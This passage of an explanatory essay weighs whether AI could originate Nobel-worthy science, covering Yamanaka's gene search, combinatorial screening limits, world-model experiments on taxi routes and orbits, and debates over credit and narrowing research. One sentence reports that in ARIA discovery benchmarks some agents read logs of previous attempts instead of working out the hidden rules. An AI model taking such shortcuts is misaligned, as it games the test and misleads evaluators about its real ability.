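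**Descriptions are imprecise.** A set of coordinates describes a Go position completely, but a published finding may be vague, incomplete or wrong. Kitano's answer was the system of competing knowledge graphs, which keeps rival interpretations until evidence decides between them.

**Experiments are slow and expensive.** A Go program can finish a game quickly and get a definite result, while an experiment on living cells may take weeks and give an unclear answer. Kitano hoped to reduce the cost with robots and with microfluidic devices, which handle tiny amounts of liquid. An analysis of 1,628 papers had found that commercial robots could already carry out 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols.

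Kitano also mentioned a robotic system that had found good conditions for growing retinal cells among 200 million possible combinations. It used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose each test, so this impressive result came from searching selectively rather than trying every combination. In the cases Coley and colleagues examined, computer guidance often cut the number of experiments needed to find a good candidate by a factor of 2 to 10, and sometimes by 100 to 1,000.

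### How Yamanaka found four factors among 24

Yamanaka's experiment is the best of Kitano's examples for seeing how a search can succeed, because the published paper gives every step. Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006), in *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, started with 24 candidate genes. Each gene could be either in or out of the recipe, so there were 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible subsets. Even if someone had told them that the answer contained exactly four genes, they would have had 10,626 sets to choose from, and each test took more than two weeks. They needed far fewer:

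| What they put into the cells | Combinations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each gene alone | 24 | No surviving colonies |
| All 24 genes together | 1 | 22 colonies, some resembling stem cells |
| All 24 with one left out | 24 | Ten genes whose absence delayed and reduced the colonies |
| Those ten together | 1 | More stem-cell-like colonies than with all 24 |
| The ten with one left out | 10 | Four genes that clearly mattered |
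| Those four together | 1 | About as many colonies as with the ten |

That makes 61 combinations, not counting repeats. They then tried the four possible sets of three and the six possible pairs, which brings the total to 71. None of these ten produced the same kind of cell.

The shortcut worked because the 20 unnecessary genes did little harm, so a single test of the whole pool could show that it contained the four important ones. Each of those four also made a visible difference when missing, so the researchers could find them by removing one gene at a time. These conditions do not always hold in biology. If two of the unnecessary genes had each blocked the process, the pool would have failed, and so would every version of it with one gene removed. If two of the important genes could have replaced each other, removing either would have made no difference, and the researchers might have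 discarded both.

No single gene produced a colony, and neither did any pair of the final four, so a search that began with the best single gene and added others would have had no early results to guide it. This is the horizon problem on a small scale, and one pooled test overcame it. Kazutoshi Takahashi suggested testing the pool as practice for a larger screen. Yamanaka did not expect the right genes to be among the 24 and had already started preparing to test many more.

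The researchers narrowed the search most before the first experiment, when they reduced roughly 20,000 genes to 24. They reasoned that genes that keep embryonic stem cells in their special state might also restore other cells to it. Yamanaka searched a public database for genes that were much more active in those stem cells than in other tissues, and the team added several that earlier research had linked to stem cells or tumours. There are about 6.7 quadrillion ways to choose four genes from 20,000. Limiting the search to 24 candidates left roughly one in 630 billion of those combinations.

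Kitano was right that this discovery was a search, and a machine could have done much of it. But the search was short because the researchers had a good idea about where to look.

### Pairs and triples of human genes

A search without such an idea soon faces too many combinations to test. Biologists often want to know which genes interact, meaning that changing both has an effect nobody would predict from changing each alone. For example, a cell might survive the loss of either gene but die if it loses both. Such pairs are valuable in cancer research because a drug that blocks one gene could kill tumour cells that have already lost the other, while sparing healthy cells.

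People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Suppose an automated laboratory could test a million combinations a day:

| Genes changed together | Number of combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20,000 | About half an hour |
| Two | 200 million | 200 days |
| Three | 1.33 trillion | About 3,650 years |
| Four | 6.7 quadrillion | About 18 million years |

Testing every pair of genes is realistic. According to the University of Bonn (2026), biologists began removing almost every pair of genes in yeast, which has only about 6,000 genes, nearly three decades ago. Testing every pair is harder in human cells. *Genetic screens in isogenic mammalian cell lines without single cell cloning* puts the minimum at about 400 million genetic changes in 200 billion cells, equivalent to 5,000 screens of the whole genome.

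*Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (April 2026) presents the largest human map so far. It covers about 4 million pairs of genes, or 2 per cent of the total, and includes around 89,000 interactions. All the tests used a single line of cells, and genes that interact in one type of cell may not do so in another. Testing every pair in 200 types of cell would take about 110 years at a million tests a day.

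Faster equipment would make it easy to test every pair but would help much less with larger combinations. A laboratory ten times as fast would still need 365 years to test every triple in one type of cell. Choosing the tests well would help more. If it could reduce the work a thousandfold, the upper end of the range that Coley and colleagues reported, the search for triples would take less than four years, even without faster equipment.

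The obvious source of guidance is the results for single genes and pairs. These would point to many of the important triples, but not to three genes that have no visible effect until all three change at once. Kitano wanted exhaustive search to catch such cases, but there are too many triples to test them all. Exhaustive search fully protects against the horizon problem only where a laboratory can test every possibility, which for human genes means single genes, pairs in a few types of cell, and larger combinations from a short list.

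Researchers already select which gene pairs to test. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* builds on the finding that, in yeast, interactions are especially common within large groups of genes that work closely together. It proposes using similar groups in human cells to decide which pairs to test first. This should find interactions quickly, but it will tend to miss those between genes that nobody thinks are related. A laboratory could keep some of the benefit of Kitano's exploration, while giving up few targeted tests, by reserving perhaps a tenth of its tests for pairs chosen at random.

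Making and using even a complete map of pairs would require a person or machine to choose the type of cell and what to measure, then pick from tens of thousands of interactions the few worth years of further work. A machine might learn to make these choices, as AlphaGo Zero learned to choose moves, but it would have far less to learn from. A Go program finds out whether it won at the end of every game, whereas Yamanaka's team did not learn how the Fbx15 mice would be useful until they needed a way to test their 24 genes.

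## The argument that current AI cannot originate new science

Kitano's search can succeed only if the machine tests the right hypothesis, and many AI researchers doubt that current systems could generate it. They give four reasons, which people often treat as one: language models only recombine what people have written, have no experience of the world, cannot judge and redirect their own reasoning, and answer questions well without challenging accepted beliefs.

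These objections apply to today's methods, and none implies that a machine could never do original science. How much they matter for 2050 depends on how hard it would be to add the missing ability.

### Recombining what people have written

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Training rewards it for writing what a person would probably have written. A new idea is not yet in that text, so training does not directly reward the model for producing one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argued in comments reported by Fortune (2025) that in discovery, as in art, people want the most interesting result, which is seldom the most likely one.

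In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. The main example is general relativity. Einstein had very few observations to go on, so finding patterns in data could not have produced the theory.

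One reply is that recombination can itself be discovery. Yamanaka's four genes were already known, and the discovery was what they did together. One of Wolf's own examples of a paradigm shift is the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won a Nobel Prize for this work, which applied a known mechanism to a different problem. If that counts as recombination, a machine that can only recombine could still make a prize-winning discovery.

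The sceptics can answer that the hard part is choosing which combinations to try. Texts describe many combinations that worked and few that failed, so a model may learn little from them about how to choose.

AI systems have proved open conjectures, which refutes the claim that models can only repeat what people know, since one important new result is enough to refute it. These proofs don't refute Zahavy's narrower claim, because a proof can start from axioms that people chose. That claim would be refuted if a system proposed a new explanatory principle from a handful of puzzling observations before any person did, and experiments then confirmed it.

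### Learning from a verifier

The second reply is that many models no longer learn only from human text. After the initial training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a verifier checks each answer, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The verifier may be a proof checker, a set of tests for a computer program or, in principle, a laboratory experiment. It rewards a correct answer even if no person would have thought of it. Human text contains no such signal, since it shows what people wrote but often not whether they were right. AlphaGo Zero went further and learned Go without any human games.

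Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. A model that finds a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes in 10,000 attempts. If it would succeed only once in a billion attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce none, and the training will have nothing to reinforce. Developers can begin with easier problems and work up, but this helps only if the easier problems prepare the model for the hard one.

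A verifier is also useful only once someone has posed a question. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 astonished expert commentators, and people often cite it as proof that AI can be original. Wolf argues in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that the move was a straight-A student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and that an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing the game. Wolf also expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said in advance that this would not count as such a breakthrough either. Wolf wanted to see something like a connection between unrelated fields that opened a new area of research.

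Wolf is right that answering a question differs from finding one, but scientists win Nobel Prizes for answering questions that others posed. Reinforcement learning could therefore be enough for reading 1, under which a machine only has to do the decisive work. Reading 2 also requires the machine to choose the question, so Wolf's objection still applies to it.

### Experience of the world

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that researchers draw on lived experience when they work out basic principles. AI systems experience the world only through the data people give them, so he expects them to have difficulty asking fresh, creative questions. He accepts that AI can accelerate science, but thinks it is hype to talk of AI making Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists.

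The argument is weaker for subjects that nobody experiences directly. No physicist has felt the spin of an electron, and physicists know about it through instruments whose readings a machine could also receive. Stronger support for the argument comes from two experiments led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard, in which models made excellent predictions without learning the underlying structure.

### The New York taxi experiment

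*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that gives good directions has learned the street map. It used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A program generated routes between these points and wrote each one as a sequence of the origin, the destination and directions such as "north" or "east".

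They made three training sets. One contained the shortest routes, another contained the routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third contained random wanderings. The largest set had 91 million routes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on each set to predict the next direction. The models had either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and were never given the map.

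The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the models had learned a coherent map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, they have the same options from there, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the last model's routes, it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional random errors could not explain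 this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The weakness appeared when the models had to handle detours. With detours at only 1 per cent of turns, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes about two-thirds of the time, down from 99 per cent. The model trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

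That contrast is a problem for Kambhampati's argument, because neither model had any experience of streets and the difference came from a larger and more varied set of data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, improved the result further. They made six passes through the random routes instead of one, and trained the model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. With detours at three-quarters of turns, 95 per cent of its routes were valid, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary transformer given the same number of passes. The remaining errors in its map were sparse and mostly local. But when two routes led to the same corner, it gave them identical continuations only 71 per cent of the time.

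### The planetary orbit experiment

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else. The gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

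They simulated 10 million sequences, each following up to ten planets around a star, which came to 20 billion tokens. They recorded every position as two coordinates and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is the maximum.)

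To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit the data. If the model had organised its knowledge around the masses, relative positions and relative velocities used in Newtonian mechanics, it should use them when generalising from a few examples of a new task. The researchers created 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model on each data set and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

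The team also tested whether the model had learned the force. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

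The same paper's work on the board game Othello suggests a reason. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. Its training on prediction had not required it to track anything beyond which moves were legal.

### Replications and replies

Two groups re-examined the orbit experiment in February 2026 and blamed different parts of it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blamed the use of fine-tuning as a probe, because it alters the network and may destroy what the researchers want to measure. They trained a model of the same size, left it unchanged, and tried to calculate the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity. In 50 tests outside the range of the training data, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning,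 the correlation was 0.05. A readout from the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the first readout's accuracy came from what the network had computed. They traced the damage partly to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to the bins. At the start of training, the model has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. They examined the original model and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters. A model that cannot measure distances accurately has little chance of finding a force that depends on distance.

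They therefore replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate. The new model learned Kepler's version. When it could use the previous 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results reversed, to 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

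These replies undermine the claim that the orbit model had learned nothing about force, but neither shows a machine doing what Newton did. Both teams knew which quantity to look for, and a readout can find information that the model does not use. In the taxi experiment, a similar readout identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the maps were incoherent. Liu and colleagues also knew from Newtonian mechanics that two positions would be enough, so they limited their model to two. Without that limit, the model predicted better by fitting ellipses, so training for accuracy favoured Kepler's account of orbits over Newton's. They acknowledge that an AI physicist working alone would need a further mechanism to search for laws and write them down.

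### From small models to large ones

The two experiments show that a model can predict almost perfectly and still represent what it is predicting incoherently. Accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of understanding, however large the model. But the experiments cannot show that large general models have the same fault. The orbit model received only positions and could not write down a hypothesis, run a program or test a formula against data, all of which a large model with the right tools can do.

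Direct evidence about large models is thin and predates the much stronger models now available. In 2025 Vafa's team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems, with the force at 10 of the 450 points in each, but did not tell them that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor, although all three models had surely met Newton's law many times in training. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible.

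A fairer test would use laws that no model could have read about. ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has built benchmarks in which agents must discover the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs tried to look up previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

To refute Kambhampati's argument, a system trained only on text and recorded data would have to choose a new question about the physical world and find a principle that held far outside the conditions in its data. Success by a system that learned through a robot body would not count against the argument, because that system would have had the experience Kambhampati thinks is missing.

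### Judging and redirecting its own reasoning

Yolanda Gil's objection concerns meta-reasoning, the ability to evaluate and adjust one's own reasoning. It lets a scientist judge which experiment would be most useful and revise a theory when the results contradict it. Yamanaka needed it when the mice in his cholesterol project developed liver tumours. A system without meta-reasoning might have recorded a failed treatment and moved on to the next gene.

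Gil told Scientific American that language models have drawn attention away from research on such abilities, and that Nobel-worthy discoveries will remain distant if this continues. Gil also thought the field would advance much faster if a government put a billion dollars into fundamental research. The objection is therefore partly about research priorities, which funders could change long before 2050.

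Current systems already do some of what Gil describes. Agents revise their plans when a step fails, and *AutoDiscovery* returns to neglected lines of enquiry. But people wrote the rule that tells *AutoDiscovery* when to switch, and the system cannot decide that surprise is the wrong thing to pursue. Reinforcement learning might teach better judgement, since a model that abandons dead ends early should succeed more often, but a long research project may provide only one reward after months of work. Agents do much better on single research tasks than on whole projects. This would be expected if Gil is right, but ordinary mistakes that build up over many steps would have the same effect.

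Researchers could settle the matter by running the same language-model system on a set of long projects, sometimes letting it change its methods and aims and sometimes holding it to its original plan. Gil's objection would fail if the system, when allowed to make changes, regularly noticed its own mistakes, changed course without human help and made better discoveries than it did when held to the plan.

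### Challenging accepted answers

Wolf wrote the 2025 essay in response to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf feared that current methods would instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He drew partly on his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concluded that genius takes more than being an excellent student, because a breakthrough may require someone to reject what they have learned, as Copernicus did.

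Wolf also criticised the tests that developers use to measure progress. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath consist of very hard questions with definite answers that the examiners already know. A high score shows that a model is an excellent student, but Wolf thought the same skills might be of little help in finding a new question.

Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of the Earth moving through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Both explanations fit the 1887 result, so a verifier that checked only for that fit would have rewarded them equally.

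Anyone can get a model to challenge accepted beliefs by asking it for a hundred assumptions that might be wrong, but most of the challenges would be mistaken. As with Kitano's minority reports, the valuable skill is knowing which ones to pursue.

Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery made after its training data ended, to see whether it would generate the right questions. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a similar assessment, in which an AI system must independently rediscover a known breakthrough. Using a great discovery from the past requires a model trained only on text written before it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of historical text. The text ends in 1913, two years before Einstein completed general relativity.

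Another such model was also trained with reinforcement learning. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer first used 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained it to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict the physics of the time. It scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better. However, people chose the contradictions and presented them to the model, whereas Wolf would want it to notice for itself that something was wrong.

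Today's large models train on trillions of tokens, far more than either of these, so a historical model might fail only because it had too little training data. Success would be much more informative. Wolf's objection would be seriously weakened if a model trained only on the physics of 1904 abandoned the ether without a hint and worked out what followed. The objection would also fail if a current system rejected something that most experts in a field believe, on a question nobody had asked it to examine, and experiments proved the system right.

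## The argument that discovery remains a human achievement

A good enough machine could overcome every objection that Zahavy, Kambhampati, Gil and Wolf raise, but some sceptics would still not change their minds. Some of them think that communities make discoveries and that a machine is part of the equipment, like a telescope. Others think that a result becomes scientific knowledge only when people understand it. Still others accept that machines may discover things but expect science to become narrower if researchers rely on them heavily.

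### Knowledge as the work of communities

Some people think AI companies misdescribe science when they present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. James O'Donnell reported this view in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), after biologists disputed an enzyme finding that Anthropic had credited to its AI agents. According to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor* (2026), O'Donnell accepted that the agents had done real scientific work in sifting 200,000 candidates, but thought that asking whether the AI itself had made a discovery left only two possible verdicts, "breakthrough or bust".

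Yamanaka's discovery of how to reprogram cells also depended on other people. He used a public database, other laboratories' research and a colleague's suggestion. If only communities discover things, then Yamanaka did not make this discovery either. But if he deserves the credit because he did so much of the decisive work, sceptics need a further reason to deny it to a machine that did as much.

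One possible reason that discovery remains human is that a discoverer must have some standing among scientists. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman consider whether this standing might come from being a trusted inquirer, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or having the right credentials. Against this requirement, they cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered that hand-washing reduced deaths from fever in a maternity ward, even though the medical community rejected his finding. But Semmelweis had some standing as a doctor with a hospital post, and Duede and Friedman acknowledge that a true counterexample would need a complete outsider. They also accept that most current AI systems lack standing, though they see this as a social convention that could change.

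Accountability may be harder to transfer to AI. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to accountability, framing problems and judging results. If a published finding turns out to be fraudulent or dangerous, someone has to answer for it, and a machine cannot lose its job or reputation as a scientist can. This is a reason to have a responsible person on every project, but that person need not be the discoverer.

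The sociologist Harry Collins makes a more demanding version of the argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, where he argues that human intelligence resides in groups rather than in individual brains. No one spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and no speaker controls how the language develops. Scientists similarly absorb a field's knowledge by immersion, and at the frontier they have to invent new language together for problems that nobody foresaw.

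Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where people have already agreed what the entities and the data are. These may include some that people could never make. But Collins doubts that a computer can decide what counts as data. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws, but it worked on data that already fitted them. Kepler had to find the pattern in raw observations.

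This argument still depends on what machines can do, because Collins would accept a machine that mimicked membership of a human group well enough. Collins says only that nobody has built one yet. A good test would be whether a machine working alongside researchers could introduce a concept that they adopted because their work needed it. Collins also concedes a lot to Kitano by describing molecular biology as a science of fixed entities and relationships, which makes it suitable for machines. A prize-winning discovery about the molecules behind a disease could satisfy reading 1 without any new language.

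### What would have happened without the machine

King answers the argument from communities with the causal test behind reading 1. Under this test, a machine gets credit for a discovery only if it made an essential intellectual contribution and the discovery was unlikely without it.

Duede and Friedman apply a similar test to online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to pack them into as few bins as possible without knowing what will come next. Under a standard rule, "best fit", each item goes into the bin that will have the least space left. Researchers asked a language model to write code that scored the bins differently. An evaluator ran the code on test sequences and counted the bins used, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve. After about a million cycles, the system produced a new rule that packs items tightly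 but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the system with this discovery because the human researchers "could not have gotten there alone".

That reason is not enough by itself, since it would also credit the telescope with discovering Jupiter's moons. Duede and Friedman reply that calculators and similar tools only speed up work that people could do in principle, whereas the AI system worked out how to solve the problem. Their reply suits calculators better than telescopes, which show things nobody could see unaided. King's criterion deals with both because it also requires an intellectual contribution, which the bin-packing system made by supplying the rule and the telescope did not, since it supplied no hypothesis.

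Asking what would have happened without the discoverer also gives odd results for humans. Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at natural selection independently by 1858, so biology would have had the theory without Charles Darwin, but nobody concludes that Darwin discovered nothing. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular team would have found the answer with the time and tools it had. Even then, the machine would seldom get all the credit. The bin-packing rule would not exist without the people who chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, so a defender of collective knowledge can accept King's causal account and still call the whole team the discoverer.

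### Results that nobody understands

In Stockholm on 6 December 2026, Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel, two of that year's three Nobel laureates in medicine, discussed AI as a tool. They had won for optogenetics, a method of controlling nerve cells with light. According to Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), Nagel said that scientists have to interpret AI's answers and "check if this is really true". Deisseroth said AI was helping to show what methods of reasoning can achieve. Once people know that something can be understood, he said, they can take the time to understand it, which "opens up a path forward". He added that he understands things by putting them into his own words.

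Of the two laureates, Nagel asked for results to be checked and Deisseroth asked to understand them. Machines can do much of the checking, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician has followed and an automated laboratory can repeat an experiment. Deisseroth has to do the understanding himself, but he expected it to come after the AI's result. Neither man is reported as saying that a machine could not make a discovery.

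Sceptics who want understanding first can point to the model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but whose force predictions yielded absurd formulas. Its user would have excellent forecasts but would still lack a law of gravity. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists often treat an accurate predictor as an explanation. They cite experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after learning only that scientists understood it. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, as did students who answered test questions with AI assistance.

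Duede and Friedman reply that a discoverer need not understand the discovery. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed some "scruff" in a new radio telescope's readings. She could not explain it, but she collected more data and took the data to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The scruff turned out to come from the first known pulsar. Duede and Friedman therefore define discovery as revealing or closing a gap in knowledge. By this definition Bell Burnell made a discovery, whereas the Chinese farmers who dug up pieces of the Terracotta Army in 1974 only exposed something by accident.

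The definition would also avoid one of King's objections. In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, King said that a language model "doesn't even know what it's doing is science". However, Bell Burnell understood enough to see that the signal was odd and worth pursuing, and other astronomers soon explained it. Her case shows that discovery can come before understanding, but not that science could do without understanding altogether.

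Knowing that something is true is different from knowing why. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The earlier knowledge was real and useful, but Vane shared a Nobel Prize for research on the mechanism. A machine's unexplained result could likewise be real knowledge if it survived testing, but still not meet Nordén's requirement that a prizeworthy discovery open a door to further understanding.

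People also rely constantly on results they cannot check. A biologist who uses a published protein structure has rarely repeated the measurements, and few users of a statistical package could derive its formulas. Messeri and Crockett agree that this division of labour lets people know far more than they could alone. Most of modern science would fail a test that required every user to understand every result.

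But the biologist can usually find someone who does understand the measurements, whereas with an opaque machine there may be nobody to ask. That makes mistakes harder to catch, especially when researchers build one model on the output of another. The difference would shrink if the machine could explain its reasoning and answer criticism, as Kitano's second goal for an AI Scientist requires.

Kitano has also argued that machine science may be a different form of science, free from some of the limits of human thought. Suppose a machine divides a disease into 300 types, using more features than anyone can keep in mind, and correctly predicts which drug will help each patient. Doctors should use the classification even if nobody can explain what defines each type. It might lead to further discoveries, but only by other machines. Whether it advanced understanding would then depend on whether a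 machine's understanding counts, which Nobel committees have not yet had to decide.

### Whether AI narrows research

Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, were concerned more with how AI would affect science than with who gets the credit. They reviewed proposals for using AI in research and found four roles for it. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate generates data in place of measurements or human participants, a Quant analyses data too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter judges papers and grant proposals. Each role is meant to make science more productive and more objective.

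Messeri and Crockett feared that AI tools would create monocultures in science, and that this could lead to a period in which "we produce more but understand less". A farmer who plants a single crop gains efficiency, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. In science, questions that suit AI would attract more researchers because the answers come faster. Scientists might then believe that only the hypotheses AI can test are worth testing. Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale in psychology, where the move to online studies made questionnaires more common and observations of behaviour rarer. Messeri and Crockett also worried that viewpoints would narrow, because a tool that seems neutral still reflects the assumptions of its makers and its data.

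They thought better technology would not remove this danger, because people would trust a more impressive system more. They did not oppose all use of AI, and recommended diverse research teams as one safeguard. Their article was mainly a warning based on psychology and the history of science, but larger studies have since measured some of what they predicted.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used one language model to identify papers that had used AI and another to map all the papers, placing those on similar subjects close together. They measured the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covered on this map. The diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for others, and the gap appeared in more than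 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Engagement between scientists was also 22 per cent lower. However, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covered 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, including the social sciences. It distinguished research that used AI as a method from research that only mentioned it. The research that used AI clustered in fewer topics and relied more on established statistical methods. It was also cited more and, in most fields outside the physical sciences and engineering, retracted more often.

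These findings support the prediction of narrowing, but the effect so far is small. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so the 4.63 per cent does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of their collection. The cause is also uncertain, because AI needs data, and scientists who already work on data-rich subjects have more reason to adopt it. Most of the AI papers used older machine learning, and the team calls its analysis of generative AI preliminary.

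More capable systems might have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes safe, incremental work cheaper, so scientists do more of it. Above some level of capability, AI makes it worthwhile to explore further from existing knowledge. These models are theoretical, but the paper also mentions research settings where AI has already directed attention to neglected areas. C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project page for the study by Hao and colleagues, recommends AI that looks for surprises and expands what scientists can observe and test.

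The claim that scientists would understand less has weaker support. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites 2025 findings that complex writing in manuscripts used to go with better research but now goes with weaker research because of language models. This makes papers harder to judge, but the findings don't measure what scientists understand.

In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Messeri said that AI is also taking over tasks that train junior scientists. Hao and colleagues found that teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, so the tools may help those who get a place on a team while reducing the number of places. If fewer people learn to do research, fewer will be able to check what AI produces.

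These findings don't count against reading 1 or 2, since a machine could make a great discovery while research as a whole became narrower. They matter more for reading 3, which requires good findings across many fields. An AI that followed the incentives of today's scientists would probably concentrate on the same data-rich subjects. Kitano's exploration-driven search is meant to do the opposite, but these studies cannot test it because people chose the topics.

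### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

One way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to imagine that both sides know exactly who did what and what would have happened otherwise. Any disagreement that remains is about the meaning of "discovery" or about what people value in science.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine take part in a scientific community as a person does? | Fact | Whether researchers come to depend on concepts it introduces |
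| Would the team have succeeded without the machine? | Fact | Similar teams working on the same problem without it |
| Does AI narrow research? | Fact | A trial that gives AI tools to some research groups at random |
| Is the discoverer the machine, the team or the community? | Word | An agreed rule for giving credit |
| Is a confirmed result that nobody can explain a discovery? | Word | An agreed definition, which may differ between a drug and a theory |

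Whether a machine's finding is called a "discovery" still matters, because credit affects careers, funding and the reputations of AI companies. Duede and Friedman limit those consequences by insisting that a machine can make a discovery without being a scientist or deserving a prize. For judging what AI can do, a workable definition of a genuine discovery is a new, true and significant finding to which the machine made a necessary contribution. Anyone who reserves the word for people will have to answer no to all three readings of the question, in 2050 or later, even if machines are by then finding cures and laws of physics.

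## AlphaFold and other prediction systems

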